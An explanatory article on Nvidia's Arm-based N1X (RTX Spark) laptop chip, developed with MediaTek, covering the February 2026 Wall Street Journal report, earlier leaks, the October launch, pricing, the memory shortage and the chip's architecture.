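# Nvidia's Arm PC chip with MediaTek: the February 2026 Wall Street Journal report and what followed

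## What did the Wall Street Journal report in February 2026?

On 22 February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that laptops with a new Nvidia processor would go on sale that year from Dell, Lenovo and other PC makers. Nvidia leads the market in chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and first became known for its graphics cards for PC gamers. The main processor of a Windows laptop has nearly always come from Intel or AMD. Nvidia developed its new chip, the N1X, with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. The N1X uses an architecture from the British company Arm, but developers wrote most Windows programs for the x86 architecture. Nvidia unveiled the product on 1 June 2026 under the brand RTX Spark, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Is Taking On Intel and AMD With AI Chip for Computers* (2026), and the first laptops followed on 16 October.

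### The article and its sources

The Journal's article ran under the headline "Nvidia Wants to Be the Brain of Consumer PCs Once Again". The technology writer Siegler quotes it at length in *NVIDIA Inside* and names its author as Jie. Jie wrote that Nvidia had two collaborations on PC chips, one with Intel (announced in 2025) and one with MediaTek. The Dell and Lenovo models in the article belong to the MediaTek project.

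According to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter*, a newswire summary, the Journal cited unnamed "people familiar with Nvidia's supply chain" who said Dell, Lenovo and others were working with Nvidia on models that would use the chip. Nvidia and MediaTek did not immediately answer MT Newswires' requests for comment. Supply-chain sources probably know a good deal about which machines are in development, since suppliers have to make parts months ahead. They are less likely to know when Nvidia, Microsoft and the PC makers will agree to start selling them.

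Jie wrote in the Journal that the chips were "set to hit the market this year", but the report said only that the first PCs "could" arrive in the first half, according to MT Newswires' summary. Some retellings dropped that uncertainty. Thurrott's *Nvidia Poised to Re-Enter PC Market with Arm Chips*, for example, said that Dell, Lenovo and others "will begin selling" the machines in the first half of 2026. The October launch fell within the year Jie gave, but after the half-year that the sources had thought possible.

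Jie wrote that Nvidia and its partners hoped to make PCs lighter and thinner without giving up battery life, so that Windows machines could compete more directly with Apple's MacBooks. Thurrott, a news site about Microsoft products, objected that Qualcomm, another American chip company, had already achieved this with its Arm-based Snapdragon X processors. The objection seems fair on thinness and battery life, but it leaves out the graphics processor, where Nvidia has most to offer.

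The article also covered why Nvidia wanted a place in laptops even though it expected no big profit from them soon. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, has put laptop sales at roughly 150 million a year. In September 2025 he said that machines in which one chip serves as both main processor and graphics processor were "largely unaddressed" by Nvidia. Jason Tsai, an analyst at the Taiwanese technology publisher Digitimes, told the Journal that Nvidia was "becoming more integrated into the next-generation PC ecosystem", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Nvidia Readies New Arm-Based Chips for Dell, Lenovo Laptops* (2026). TechRepublic also reported analysts' warning that the laptops would have to cost between $1,000 and $1,500 to become more than a luxury niche.

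### CPU, GPU and system-on-a-chip

The central processing unit, or CPU, is a computer's general-purpose processor. It runs the operating system and most of what a program does, and it is good at long sequences of varied steps where each step depends on the previous result. A modern CPU has several cores, each of which can run its own sequence of instructions.

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers built the first ones to work out the colour of every pixel on a screen, which means repeating the same arithmetic millions of times on different numbers. These calculations can run in parallel because one pixel seldom has to wait for another. Running an AI model is similar. It consists mostly of multiplying and adding the entries of huge tables of numbers, and a GPU can split that work among thousands of small arithmetic units. This is how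 Nvidia, which sold graphics cards to gamers, came to supply the AI industry.

In a conventional gaming laptop, the CPU and GPU are separate chips, and the GPU has its own memory. A system-on-a-chip, or SoC, puts the CPU, GPU and other components into one package, as phones have done for many years. One benefit is lower power use. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Tips Hand On N1 AI PC Chip Plans* explains that an SoC eliminates the link between the two chips, the GPU's separate power supply and its private connection to memory. HotHardware credits this for handheld game consoles such as the ASUS ROG Ally X, which run demanding games on about 30 watts. The drawback is that the CPU and GPU have to share one connection to memory, and a powerful GPU can easily need more data than that connection delivers.

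### Why x86 programs do not run directly on Arm

Every CPU has an instruction set, the list of operations it can carry out and the binary code for each. Intel and AMD processors use the x86 set. Arm licenses a different one to chip companies, including Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Nvidia.

x86 and Arm processors use different codes for the same operation, such as adding two numbers. An x86 processor keeps the numbers it is working on in small internal stores called registers, and the code for adding one register to another can be as short as two bytes, such as 01 D8 in hexadecimal notation. On a 64-bit Arm processor, the same addition takes four bytes, with different values. All instructions in that set are four bytes long, while x86 instructions range from one byte to fifteen. If an Arm processor ran an x86 program directly, it would divide the instructions in the wrong places, and the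 bytes would stand for unrelated operations or none.

Programmers usually write in a language such as C++, and a compiler turns the program into code for one instruction set. A developer can therefore often make an Arm version of a Windows program by recompiling it and fixing whatever breaks. But someone has to do this for each program, and nobody may bother for an old game. Without an Arm version, the PC needs an emulator, which translates x86 instructions into Arm instructions. The translation slows programs somewhat, and it fails with some of them.

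Jie wrote that the main challenge for the Nvidia-MediaTek chip was making it work with high-end games and other applications "originally designed for the Intel standard". In 2024 Microsoft released AI PCs with Arm-based chips from Qualcomm, and many gamers complained that they could not play their favourite games on them.

### From Tegra to the DGX Spark

The words "Once Again" in the Journal's headline refer to an earlier attempt. Nvidia has made systems-on-a-chip since early 2008, when its first Tegra chip appeared, according to HotHardware. Four years later, Microsoft chose Nvidia to supply the Arm chip for Windows RT, a version of Windows 8 for Arm processors, and for its own Surface RT tablet.

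Both "failed dramatically", in Thurrott's words, and people blamed Microsoft and the early state of Arm PC chips more than they blamed Nvidia. The instruction set had a lot to do with the failure, because Windows RT had no emulator for x86 programs. The devices looked like Windows PCs and came with a version of Microsoft Office, but buyers could not install the Windows programs they already owned and were limited to apps from Microsoft's new store. Tegra chips later did very well in the Nintendo Switch, and Nvidia also makes the chip for the Switch 2. Game consoles are an easier case because studios prepare their games for the console's chip.

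Nvidia first announced work with MediaTek at Computex in 2023, when it said the two companies would combine a MediaTek system-on-a-chip with Nvidia's GPU and AI software for use in vehicles. A Taipei Times article from the time, *MediaTek teams up with Nvidia for auto solutions*, mentions speculation that the companies were also in talks about chips for Arm-based Windows notebooks. It quotes MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, on working with Nvidia in new areas "as long as it is mutually beneficial".

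The partnership's first computer was a small desktop machine. On 7 January 2025 MediaTek (2025) announced that it had worked with Nvidia on the design of the GB10, the chip for Project DIGITS, a "personal AI supercomputer" for researchers and developers. Nvidia soon renamed the machine DGX Spark, as Laptop Mag's *Computex showdown* recounts. The machine showed that the two companies could build a large Arm-based chip together, with MediaTek designing the CPU part and Nvidia the GPU, but it runs Linux, so it did not settle anything about Windows programs. The later N1X is a close relative of the GB10. In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an extension of the partnership that covers data centres and cars as well as local AI computing.

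According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia seems to have just confirmed upcoming Arm and Blackwell laptop chips*, which relied on the German site HardwareLuxx, Huang confirmed in a question-and-answer session at the CES trade show in January 2025 that Nvidia and MediaTek were working on a system-on-a-chip for ordinary users. This was a year before the remark that many headlines treated as the first confirmation.

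### The leaks of 2025 and January 2026

The names N1 and N1X were circulating by May 2025. TrendForce's *NVIDIA, MediaTek to Debut Joint PC Chips at Computex 2025* (2025) relayed a Tom's Hardware story that cited two German sites, ComputerBase and heise online. According to that story, the N1X was for desktops and the N1 for notebooks, and Nvidia would show both at Computex that month. The names were correct, but the leak was wrong about their uses, since the first laptops used the N1X. Heise online and the trade site SemiAccurate also warned that the launch could slip to 2026 in the worst case.

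The chip was delayed, and Notebookcheck repeated a rumour that "bugs and software issues" were the cause. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Actually Has a Major Release Planned for Gamers This Year* mentions a report that Nvidia was not satisfied with the first versions of the chips. The two explanations are compatible, but Nvidia confirmed neither, so both are best treated as hearsay.

Much more specific information came out in January 2026. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans Arm-Based SoCs, with Lenovo and Dell Among Early Adopters* (2026), dated 26 January, summarised a report by The Verge about six Lenovo laptops with the N1 or N1X:

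- the IdeaPad Slim 5 in 14-inch and 16-inch versions
- two variants of the 15-inch Yoga Pro 7
- the convertible Yoga 9 2-in-1
- a 15-inch gaming laptop, the Legion 7, with the model code 15N1X11

Lenovo had also set up a login-protected web page called "Nvidia N1X Portal", which TrendForce took as a sign that internal testing was under way. Dell was rumored to be planning a gaming laptop under its Alienware brand, possibly for 2026, and an XPS laptop with the same chip, which brought the total to at least eight models.

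Leaked product codes and a company web page are better evidence than an anonymous tip about a launch date, because they show that a manufacturer has already worked on particular machines, though PC makers can still drop models before release. The trade press had named Dell and Lenovo four weeks before the Journal's article, so the article mainly added that people in the supply chain had told a large newspaper much the same thing.

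### Huang's remark about "AI computers"

Between that leak and the Journal's article, Huang spoke about the chip in Taipei at the year-end party of Nvidia's Taiwan branch on Friday 30 January 2026. *Jensen Huang touts MediaTek-powered AI PC roadmap* (Chen and Chen) gives the same date. Huang was still chief executive then. He resigned on 12 November 2026, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, is interim chief executive, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026).

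Huang was talking to Taiwanese media, and most English-language stories go back to the account by UDN, a Taiwanese outlet that publishes in Chinese. English readers therefore get his remarks in translation, and the translations differ a little. In Tom's Guide's *Watch out, Intel*, the chip offers "low power consumption but excellent performance" and is for PCs with "powerful AI capabilities". HotHardware and Zuhair use the same phrase about power and performance. Club386's *Nvidia N1 laptop motherboard picture shows 128GB of LPDDR5x memory* gives a longer version, in which Huang acknowledges work with MediaTek on a very powerful system-on-a-chip for computers with "robust" AI capabilities. TechRepublic quotes the Journal's version as "low power but very powerful".

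The phrase "AI computers" comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA teases 'major release' of a new chip* and reasonably shortens the longer versions. Huang did not define it as a product category, and it does not imply any particular speed or AI feature.

Huang confirmed that Nvidia and MediaTek were making a system-on-a-chip together for computers with strong AI abilities, and that low power use was one of the aims. Bruyas (2026), who covered the event for the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS in *Jensen Huang rocks floral shirt at Nvidia's year-end party*, noted that Huang declined to give timelines, investment figures or technical details.

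Trade journalists used earlier rumours to fill in what Huang had left out. Tom's Guide said that Nvidia had finally confirmed the N1X and N1, and TweakTown wrote that Huang had brought up both chips, but neither article quotes him using either name. The clearest sign that journalists were drawing on rumours is that their launch dates conflict. Writing about the same remark, Zuhair gave an expected launch in the second half of 2026, while HotHardware expected laptops in the first half and "quite possibly Q1". At least one of those dates must have come from somewhere other than Huang, and both did if Bruyas is right.

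### Did the Journal name the N1 and N1X?

Three weeks later, accounts of the Journal's article used the same names. TweakTown's *Dell and Lenovo laptops with NVIDIA's new CPU are launching soon* says the newspaper reported a plan for laptops with "Arm-based N1 and N1X chips". Notebookcheck also presented the article as news about the N1X, and mentioned another chip, the N1V, that had appeared online shortly before.

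Other accounts suggest that the Journal's article used neither name. Neither appears in the passages Siegler quotes, which are the longest available, or in the summaries by MT Newswires, TechRepublic and Thurrott. These refer to Nvidia's laptop chips, a system-on-a-chip or the collaboration with MediaTek. Thurrott's writer was openly puzzled about which chips the Journal meant, and would have had good reason to use a product name if the article had supplied one. TweakTown had already added the names to Huang's remark. The trade press most likely added them to its accounts of the Journal's article too, though the original may mention them in passing.

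The leaks had described two chips, and did not match the eventual product on which was for laptops. If Jie wrote only of an Nvidia-MediaTek chip, the article made no prediction about the smaller N1, and its forecast for 2026 could come true with the N1X alone.

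## Did the chip arrive as reported?

The chip arrived largely as reported. Nvidia brought out an Arm-based PC chip in 2026, MediaTek helped design it, and Dell and Lenovo both sell laptops that use it. The report was least accurate about timing. Nvidia showed the chip in the first half of the year, but nobody could buy a laptop with it until the middle of October.

### From the unveiling to the first sales

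On 30 May 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the first Windows PCs with Nvidia chips would debut the following week. Huang presented RTX Spark in Taipei on 1 June, during the Computex trade show. In its press release, NVIDIA (2026) promised laptops and small desktops "this fall" from Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI, with models from Acer and Gigabyte to follow. The release gave no prices or exact date and did not use the name N1X.

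Nvidia supplied some of these details on 3 September, just before the IFA trade fair in Berlin. It made the name N1X official and said that the chip would reach laptops in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*. The larger of the two planned configurations has 20 CPU cores and 24 to 128 GB of memory. The smaller, which Nvidia planned only for laptops, has 18 CPU cores, about a sixth fewer GPU cores, and 24 or 32 GB of memory. Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026) pointed out that it was still unclear which manufacturers would ship first.

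Retailers began taking orders on 7 October. Roach (2026), in *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*, gave Friday 16 October as the first shipping date, and this time the devices shipped on schedule. Reviews appeared the day before. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* covers the larger configuration in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, while Timm, in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, tested an Asus ProArt P16 for the German site ComputerBase. An embargo kept Windows Central from publishing battery or heat measurements for the Surface, so some people who had ordered one were still waiting for those measurements when sales began.

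Four and a half months passed between the unveiling and the start of sales. Companies often show PC hardware well before it goes on sale, which may explain the mistake in the February report. A supplier who knew that Nvidia was preparing something for the first half of the year could easily have assumed that the PCs would go on sale then. Nothing confirms this, but it would fit the sources' caution about the date.

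### The claims, one by one

Most of the Journal's claims are easy to check against the product. Its report that Nvidia and its partners hoped for thinner, lighter PCs without a loss of battery life is harder to check. Nvidia's press release described laptops as thin as 14 millimetres and as light as three pounds (about 1.4 kg), and the first models are slim for machines with this much graphics power.

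The makers' figures and the reviewers' verdicts on battery life differ. Microsoft's *Surface Laptop Ultra* page lists up to 15 hours of video playback and up to 12 hours of web browsing. Microsoft measured both in September on a preproduction machine with the screen at 150 nits, which is fairly dim for a display it advertises as its brightest ever. In *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*, Killian (2026) praises that laptop's light chassis but lists "mediocre battery life" among its faults.

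| What the Journal reported in February | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chip uses an Arm design | The laptops run the Arm version of Windows 11 | Right |
| Nvidia developed it with MediaTek | Nvidia credits MediaTek with work on the CPU | Right |
| Dell, Lenovo and others would sell laptops with it | Both do, as do Asus, HP, Microsoft and MSI | Right |
| Thinner and lighter PCs | Nvidia announced models from 14 mm and three pounds | Right for the first models |
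| No sacrifice of battery life | Microsoft gives up to 12 hours of browsing; Killian calls the HP's battery life mediocre | Depends on tests of each laptop |
| On the market in 2026 | First sales on 16 October | Right |
| First PCs could arrive in the first half | Unveiled on 1 June, sold from October | Late |

The Journal's wording about the makers has proved more accurate than the more detailed leaks. Ganti (2026), in *Nvidia N1X tipped to debut this year alongside Dell and Lenovo laptops*, still expected the Alienware and Legion gaming laptops to be among the first devices, but they were not. Dell chose its XPS line instead, and Lenovo chose its Yoga brand. The leaked models may still come, but Nvidia's partners seem to have decided to start with people who edit video or write software and leave the gaming brands for later.

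### Why did it take so long?

The chip had missed several rumoured dates by the time the Journal's article appeared. The explanations come from trade publications citing unnamed sources, and neither Nvidia nor Microsoft has confirmed any of them.

Slow work on Windows is the most widely supported explanation for the delay. In July 2025 TrendForce (2025) summarised a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that the launch had slipped from the second half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The first of the newspaper's three reasons was that Microsoft was taking a long time over its new version of Windows for Arm processors. Digitimes, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's not the only reason NVIDIA's Arm chips are delayed*, also blamed Microsoft's schedule, along with Nvidia's continuing revisions of the chip and weakening demand for notebooks.

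Both publications follow Taiwan's electronics suppliers closely, so they were well placed to hear about a delay. But they may have heard about it from the same people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The information made public in 2026 is at least consistent with the Windows explanation. Microsoft worked closely with Nvidia to optimise Windows for the chip, according to Windows Central's October review, and the two companies were still announcing new Windows security functions at the unveiling in June. This does not establish that the chip was ready before Windows was.

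SemiAccurate gave a more dramatic account, reporting critical hardware defects that might require a full "respin", according to ChannelNews' *Nvidia's ARM CPU for Consumer PCs Delayed to Late 2026*. In a respin, engineers correct the design and the factory makes a new version of the chip, which is expensive and slow. SemiAccurate said that Nvidia had hoped to fix an earlier problem through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, but that the newer problem looked too serious for a firmware fix.

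SemiAccurate's account led to a correct forecast of late 2026, which is some evidence for the account, though the date could have been right for a different reason. The closely related GB10 is evidence against it, because that chip went on sale in the DGX Spark in 2025, so the design the two chips share worked well enough to sell. A defect could still have affected only the laptop chip, since the DGX Spark is a desktop that stays plugged in and runs Linux, and never has to run on a battery or start Windows. Digitimes mentioned chip revisions, which makes some hardware rework fairly likely, but SemiAccurate is the only source for the claim of critical defects.

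Ganti's unsourced mention of bugs and software issues is the weakest of the three explanations, and it could be a loose description of either of the other two.

Part of the wait may not have been a delay. Before Computex 2025, Digitimes predicted that the chips would be unveiled at the show but would not ship in meaningful volumes until the second half of 2026, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia and Mediatek's AI CPU may not see mass rollout*. That forecast came about a year and a half before the first sales and proved more accurate than most of the later ones.

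### Which models can people buy?

At the unveiling, Nvidia confirmed eight laptops and said more than 30 laptops and 10 desktops were in development, according to techyes' *These are the first confirmed nvidia rtx spark laptops* (2026), a copy of an item from The Verge. Lenovo added a ninth laptop, the Yoga 9n 2-in-1, in September, and Acer announced a small desktop.

Six manufacturers had laptops on sale soon after 16 October. Availability since then has varied by country and model. An unusually detailed list from the Malaysian dealer EMARQUE, *RTX Spark Laptops* (emarque.co), shows six laptops and two desktops that customers could buy or order from the dealer in late November. Four of the laptops and one desktop were in stock. HP had not yet set Malaysian prices, and Dell was selling its model in Malaysia through its own online store.

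The dollar prices in the table are starting prices from October, except Microsoft's, which is from mid-November. They come from the makers' and reviewers' pages and from two preorder lists, Hunt's (2026) *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* and GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99*. Prices marked RM are in Malaysian ringgit and come from EMARQUE, which advises against using American prices to estimate Malaysian ones because duty, warranty and local support change the total.

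| Model | Memory, where specified, and starting price | Availability by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 24 to 128 GB; $2,599.99 | On sale |
| Asus ProArt P14 | Up to 128 GB; $2,599.99 | On sale |
| Asus ProArt P16 | Up to 128 GB; RM18,999 | On sale |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | From 32 GB; $3,199 | On sale in the US |
| HP OmniBook X 14 | No Malaysian price yet | Announced in June |
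| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | $3,799 | On sale from Dell |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | RM13,999 | On sale, to order in Malaysia |
| Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | RM13,999 | On sale, to order in Malaysia |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | RM19,699 | On sale |
| Asus ProArt GR1X (desktop) | RM24,699 | On sale in Malaysia |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ (desktop) | RM20,999 | Preorder in Malaysia |
| Acer small desktop | No price at its announcement | Announced in September |

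The memory limits for the two Asus laptops come from Tom's Guide's *All 8 laptops launching with Nvidia RTX Spark this fall*. Microsoft sells its laptop with 24, 32, 48, 64 or 128 GB.

Starting prices can be misleading because each shop decides which versions to stock. The Surface and the Asus ProArt P14 started at the same price in the United States. At the dealer EMARQUE, the Asus started at about 50% more than the Surface (RM18,999 versus RM12,499), probably in part because EMARQUE's cheapest Asus was a better-equipped version.

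### Prices and the memory shortage

The laptops cost more than analysts had expected. In June, a leaked Morgan Stanley forecast put them between $1,799 and $2,899, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA RTX Spark Brings Blackwell AI To Windows Laptops This Fall* (2026). Notebookcheck cautioned at the time that premium models could be significantly more expensive. In September, Windows Central still thought the smaller configuration should allow laptops priced closer to $2,000.

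When orders opened, the two cheapest models used that smaller configuration and cost $2,599.99, $800 above the bottom of the Morgan Stanley range. Dell's model started $900 above the top of that range. The cheapest laptops also cost $1,100 more than the $1,500 that analysts had said in February was the most they could cost and still reach buyers beyond a luxury niche.

AiSeek's *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops arrive with up to 128 GB* (2026), an automated summary of a post on Nvidia's blog, gives a lower starting price of $2,399. GamesRadar+ found nothing below $2,599.99 among the preorders a week before the launch. Nvidia may have been counting a version that arrived later or a retailer's discount, but AiSeek does not link the price to a particular laptop. Microsoft was still charging $2,599.99 in mid-November. It was also offering up to $1,000 to buyers who traded in an older computer, in a promotion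 that invited them to give up their MacBooks.

GamesRadar+ blames the high prices on the 2026 shortage of memory chips. The shortage affects RTX Spark machines more than most laptops because a large memory is one of the main reasons to buy them. The CPU and GPU share a single pool of memory, which has to hold an AI model alongside Windows and other running programs. The machines use LPDDR5X, a low-power memory that manufacturers normally solder in place, so a buyer who might want 64 GB in two years has to pay for it now, at shortage prices.

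HP's OmniBook Ultra 16 started at $3,199 with 32 GB of memory, while the one Killian reviewed cost $6,229. The $3,030 difference is for the whole configuration, not memory alone, and none of the makers has published a breakdown.

Nvidia's changes to related products are better evidence of the shortage. It decided to offer the DGX Spark with 64 GB as well as the original 128 GB, and ComputerBase's headline, which Timm links to, attributes this to memory being too expensive. The memory limit on the smaller N1X has risen, however. Nvidia set it at 32 GB in September, but by mid-November its product page listed up to 64 GB. Buyers who want room for a larger AI model therefore no longer have to pay for the bigger GPU, provided that a laptop maker offers the smaller chip with 64 GB.

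Memory is only part of the reason for the prices. The laptops also have metal bodies and expensive displays, and the manufacturers aimed them at professionals from the start. GamesRadar+ also notes that $2,599.99 is about the usual price of a gaming laptop with Nvidia's separate RTX 5070 Ti graphics chip, whereas Nvidia had compared RTX Spark with the lower-end RTX 5070. Cheaper memory would probably narrow the price gap with ordinary laptops, but it would not make the first models mass-market machines.

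### What happened to the N1?

Nvidia had not released the smaller N1 by early December 2026. In mid-November, its product page listed two laptop versions and one desktop version of RTX Spark, all called N1X. The 18-core chip in the cheapest laptops is a cut-down N1X, but people who remember the 2025 leaks can easily mistake it for the N1.

The January leak of Lenovo's plans included the IdeaPad Slim 5, part of a range that usually sells for much less than Lenovo's Yoga Pro models. No RTX Spark version of the IdeaPad has appeared. A smaller, cheaper chip would suit it, so the N1 may be coming later, but Nvidia has not announced a date. The N1V, the other name that circulated in February, is also missing from the product page.

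## How is the chip built?

The N1X consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. One die holds the CPU, the connection to memory and most of the ports, and the other holds the GPU. NVIDIA sells two versions. The larger has 20 CPU cores, 6,144 GPU cores and up to 128 GB of memory, and the smaller has 18 CPU cores, 5,120 GPU cores and up to 64 GB.

### Is the N1X the same chip as the GB10?

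Most public information about the N1X's internal design comes from documents about the GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark. Judging by Nvidia's statements and specifications, the larger N1X and the GB10 are the same design under two names.

Huang linked the two in a September 2025 webcast. Discussing a new Arm product called N1, he said "that processor is going to go into the DGX Spark", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Huang says upcoming DGX Spark systems are powered by N1*. Nvidia now uses the name N1 only for the smaller, unreleased chip, so Huang was probably using it for the whole family. Tom's Hardware took the remark as confirmation that the chips were identical, which is slightly more than he said.

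The specifications support his account. At the Hot Chips engineering conference, NVIDIA (2025) described the GB10 as a 20-core Arm CPU joined to a Blackwell GPU, with 128 GB of shared memory and a 140-watt power limit. The desktop N1X has the same CPU core count, maximum memory and power limit. Timm also dates the N1X's architecture to the GB10's release in 2025. In June 2026, ServeTheHome's *NVIDA Introduces RTX Spark* (2026) could not tell whether the N1X was a distinct chip or a GB10 with a consumer label, while Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark Is a Direct Shot at the PC Market*, wrote that N1X was Nvidia's internal name for the GB10.

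Nvidia has not said whether the dies in the laptops are identical to those in the DGX Spark, and it may have corrected details between the two. The computers around the chip do differ. The DGX Spark has a separate high-speed network adapter for linking two machines, which the RTX Spark PCs lack, according to users in the Nvidia developer forum thread *DGX Spark vs RTX Spark*. One of them found that a DGX Spark's firmware now listed a Microsoft certificate that Windows needs to start securely, so the GB10 may be able to run Windows, though Nvidia doesn't offer it.

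### The CPU cores

The 20-core CPU has ten Cortex-X925 cores and ten Cortex-A725 cores, both designed by Arm. The X925 is faster and is meant for tasks the user is waiting on. The A725 is smaller and uses less power, so it suits background work and programs that can spread their load over many cores.

Android Authority's *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark looks like a PC chip* (2026), published in June before any laptop was on sale, gives clock speeds of 4.0 GHz for the X925 cores and 2.85 GHz for the A725 cores. A thin laptop may not sustain those speeds for long. Nvidia does not say how many of the smaller version's 18 cores are of each type. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) reports a rumour that there are nine of each, which would mean that Nvidia disables one core of each type.

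Each core has a small private cache, a store of recently used data that the core can reach much faster than main memory. The cores form two clusters of ten, and each cluster shares 16 MB of cache. Another 16 MB serves the whole chip and lets the CPU and other parts exchange data without going through main memory.

Nvidia calls this a "Grace" CPU, after its data-centre processor, and describes the design as "custom" in its press release. But Nvidia did not design the chip's cores, whereas Apple designs its own. The X925 core dates from 2024, and MediaTek also uses one in its Dimensity 9400 phone chip.

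MediaTek seems to have changed the physical layout of the X925. *RTX Spark Features Altered Cortex-X925 Cores* (Sohail, 2026) describes a comparison of die photographs by Geekerwan, a YouTube channel that analyses chips. The cores in RTX Spark are smaller than those in the Dimensity 9400, and their power rails, the metal lines that bring current to the transistors, follow the design of the newer Dimensity 9500. Geekerwan suspects that MediaTek made the changes to sustain high clock speeds under long, heavy loads.

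The photographs are good evidence of the layout, but they cannot show how fast a core runs or how hot it gets, so they are weak evidence of the layout's purpose. Engineers can also rearrange a core without changing what it does in each clock cycle, so the findings do not show that this is a new type of core.

### The GPU and its link to memory

The GPU uses Blackwell, the architecture of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 50 graphics cards. Its simple arithmetic units, called CUDA cores, are arranged in groups of 128. The larger version of the N1X has 48 groups and the smaller version has 40. Each group also contains tensor cores, which multiply the tables of numbers in AI models, and a unit for ray tracing, the simulation of light rays in a 3D scene.

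The larger version has 6,144 CUDA cores, as many as a desktop RTX 5070. Nvidia rates the GB10's GPU at 31 teraflops, or 31 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations a second. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so 6,144 cores reach 31 teraflops at about 2.5 GHz. With less power available, both the clock speed and the teraflops fall.

The GPU has no memory connection of its own. The memory controller, the circuit that reads from and writes to the memory chips, is on the CPU die. The GPU has 24 MB of cache and must request any other data over the link between the dies, according to heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor*.

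Nvidia calls the link NVLink-C2C and puts its total bandwidth at about 600 GB/s, or 300 GB/s in each direction. That is about five times the bandwidth of PCI Express 5.0, the usual connection between a computer and a graphics card. This comparison slightly overstates the N1X's advantage. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Spark vs. Apple M5 Pro* points out that most chips with built-in graphics need no such link, because their GPUs can reach the memory controller directly.

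In *GB10 or N1X?* (2025), HWCooling had expected the controller to be on the GPU die, where AMD puts it in the Ryzen AI Max. It notes that Nvidia's arrangement must add some delay and power use, though nobody outside the companies knows how much. But the link can carry all the data the memory can supply.

### Who designed what?

MediaTek designed most of the CPU die and Nvidia designed the GPU die. A diagram in Nvidia's conference slides assigns the parts:

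| Part | Designer |
|---|---|
| CPU cores | Arm, with MediaTek fitting them into the die |
| Shared caches and memory controller | MediaTek |
| USB, PCI Express, display ports and power management | MediaTek |
| Display engine and the link on the CPU die | Nvidia, with MediaTek building them in |
| GPU, video encoder and decoder | Nvidia |

Markings on the silicon support this division. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart a DGX Spark. Its *Technical Report* (2026) records "MEDIATEK 28AUG2024" on the CPU die, and its *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) records Nvidia's name and the year 2024 on the GPU die. If the dates refer to the design, as such markings usually do, the basic silicon was ready for manufacture about two years before the first RTX Spark laptop went on sale.

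HWCooling suggests that MediaTek may have done more of the work than Nvidia, even though Nvidia's GPU is the main reason to buy the chip. The GPU's performance also depended on MediaTek's memory controller, so the two companies modelled the GPU's memory traffic in detail. A poor controller would have slowed every Nvidia part that relied on it. In exchange, Nvidia got a partner with long experience of phone chips, which must use little power.

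### Manufacturing and power

TSMC, which also makes Apple's processors, produces both dies with 3-nanometre technology. TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX Spark CPU is now official* (2026) gives a total of 70 billion transistors. According to HotHardware, both dies use a version of the process called N3E, while Apple's M5 Pro uses the later N3P. TSMC says N3P is up to 10% more efficient than N3E, which gives Apple a small advantage in battery life even before differences in chip design.

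TSMC also joins the dies, using a packaging method called CoWoS-R, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025). Both dies sit on a thin layer of fine wiring, which can carry many more connections than an ordinary circuit board.

Nvidia specifies 45 to 80 watts for laptops and 140 watts for desktops. These are thermal design power figures, the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove under sustained load. Each laptop maker chooses a limit to suit its case and fans, so two laptops with the same N1X can run at different speeds. Sohail gives 110 watts for Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, well above Nvidia's laptop range. That figure may include other parts of the laptop or describe a short-term peak.

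### Does it have an NPU?

It is unclear whether the chip has an NPU, a low-power processor for small AI tasks such as blurring the background in a video call. Nvidia does not list one, and none appears in its diagram of the GB10 or among the parts named in TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip CPU Analysis*.

There is some indirect evidence that the chip has an NPU. When Microsoft introduced its Copilot+ PC category in 2024, it required an NPU capable of at least 40 trillion operations a second. Microsoft has since said that RTX Spark PCs would join the category, according to an online encyclopedia entry on Nvidia RTX Spark. Either the MediaTek die contains an NPU that Nvidia does not advertise, or Microsoft accepts the GPU instead. MediaTek puts NPUs in its phone chips, so an unadvertised one is possible. Having an NPU would make little difference for large AI models, because they run on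 the GPU.

### How unified memory works

Suppose a film artist wants to render a 90 GB 3D scene, the size Nvidia used in its June announcement. On a laptop with a separate GPU, the CPU first reads the scene from the drive into main memory and unpacks it. The graphics driver then copies the shapes and surface images over PCI Express into the GPU's own memory, and the GPU renders the picture. If the artist moves a character, the CPU works out the new positions and the driver has to copy the changed data to the GPU's memory.

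The larger problem is memory capacity, since even the top laptop version of Nvidia's RTX 5090 has only 24 GB of its own. The rendering program would have to load the scene piece by piece, which is slow, or simplify it. Some programs stop with an error instead.

On an N1X, the CPU unpacks the scene into memory that the GPU can also read, then gives the GPU the address of the data. There is no second copy, and the GPU can read a changed position as soon as the CPU has written it.

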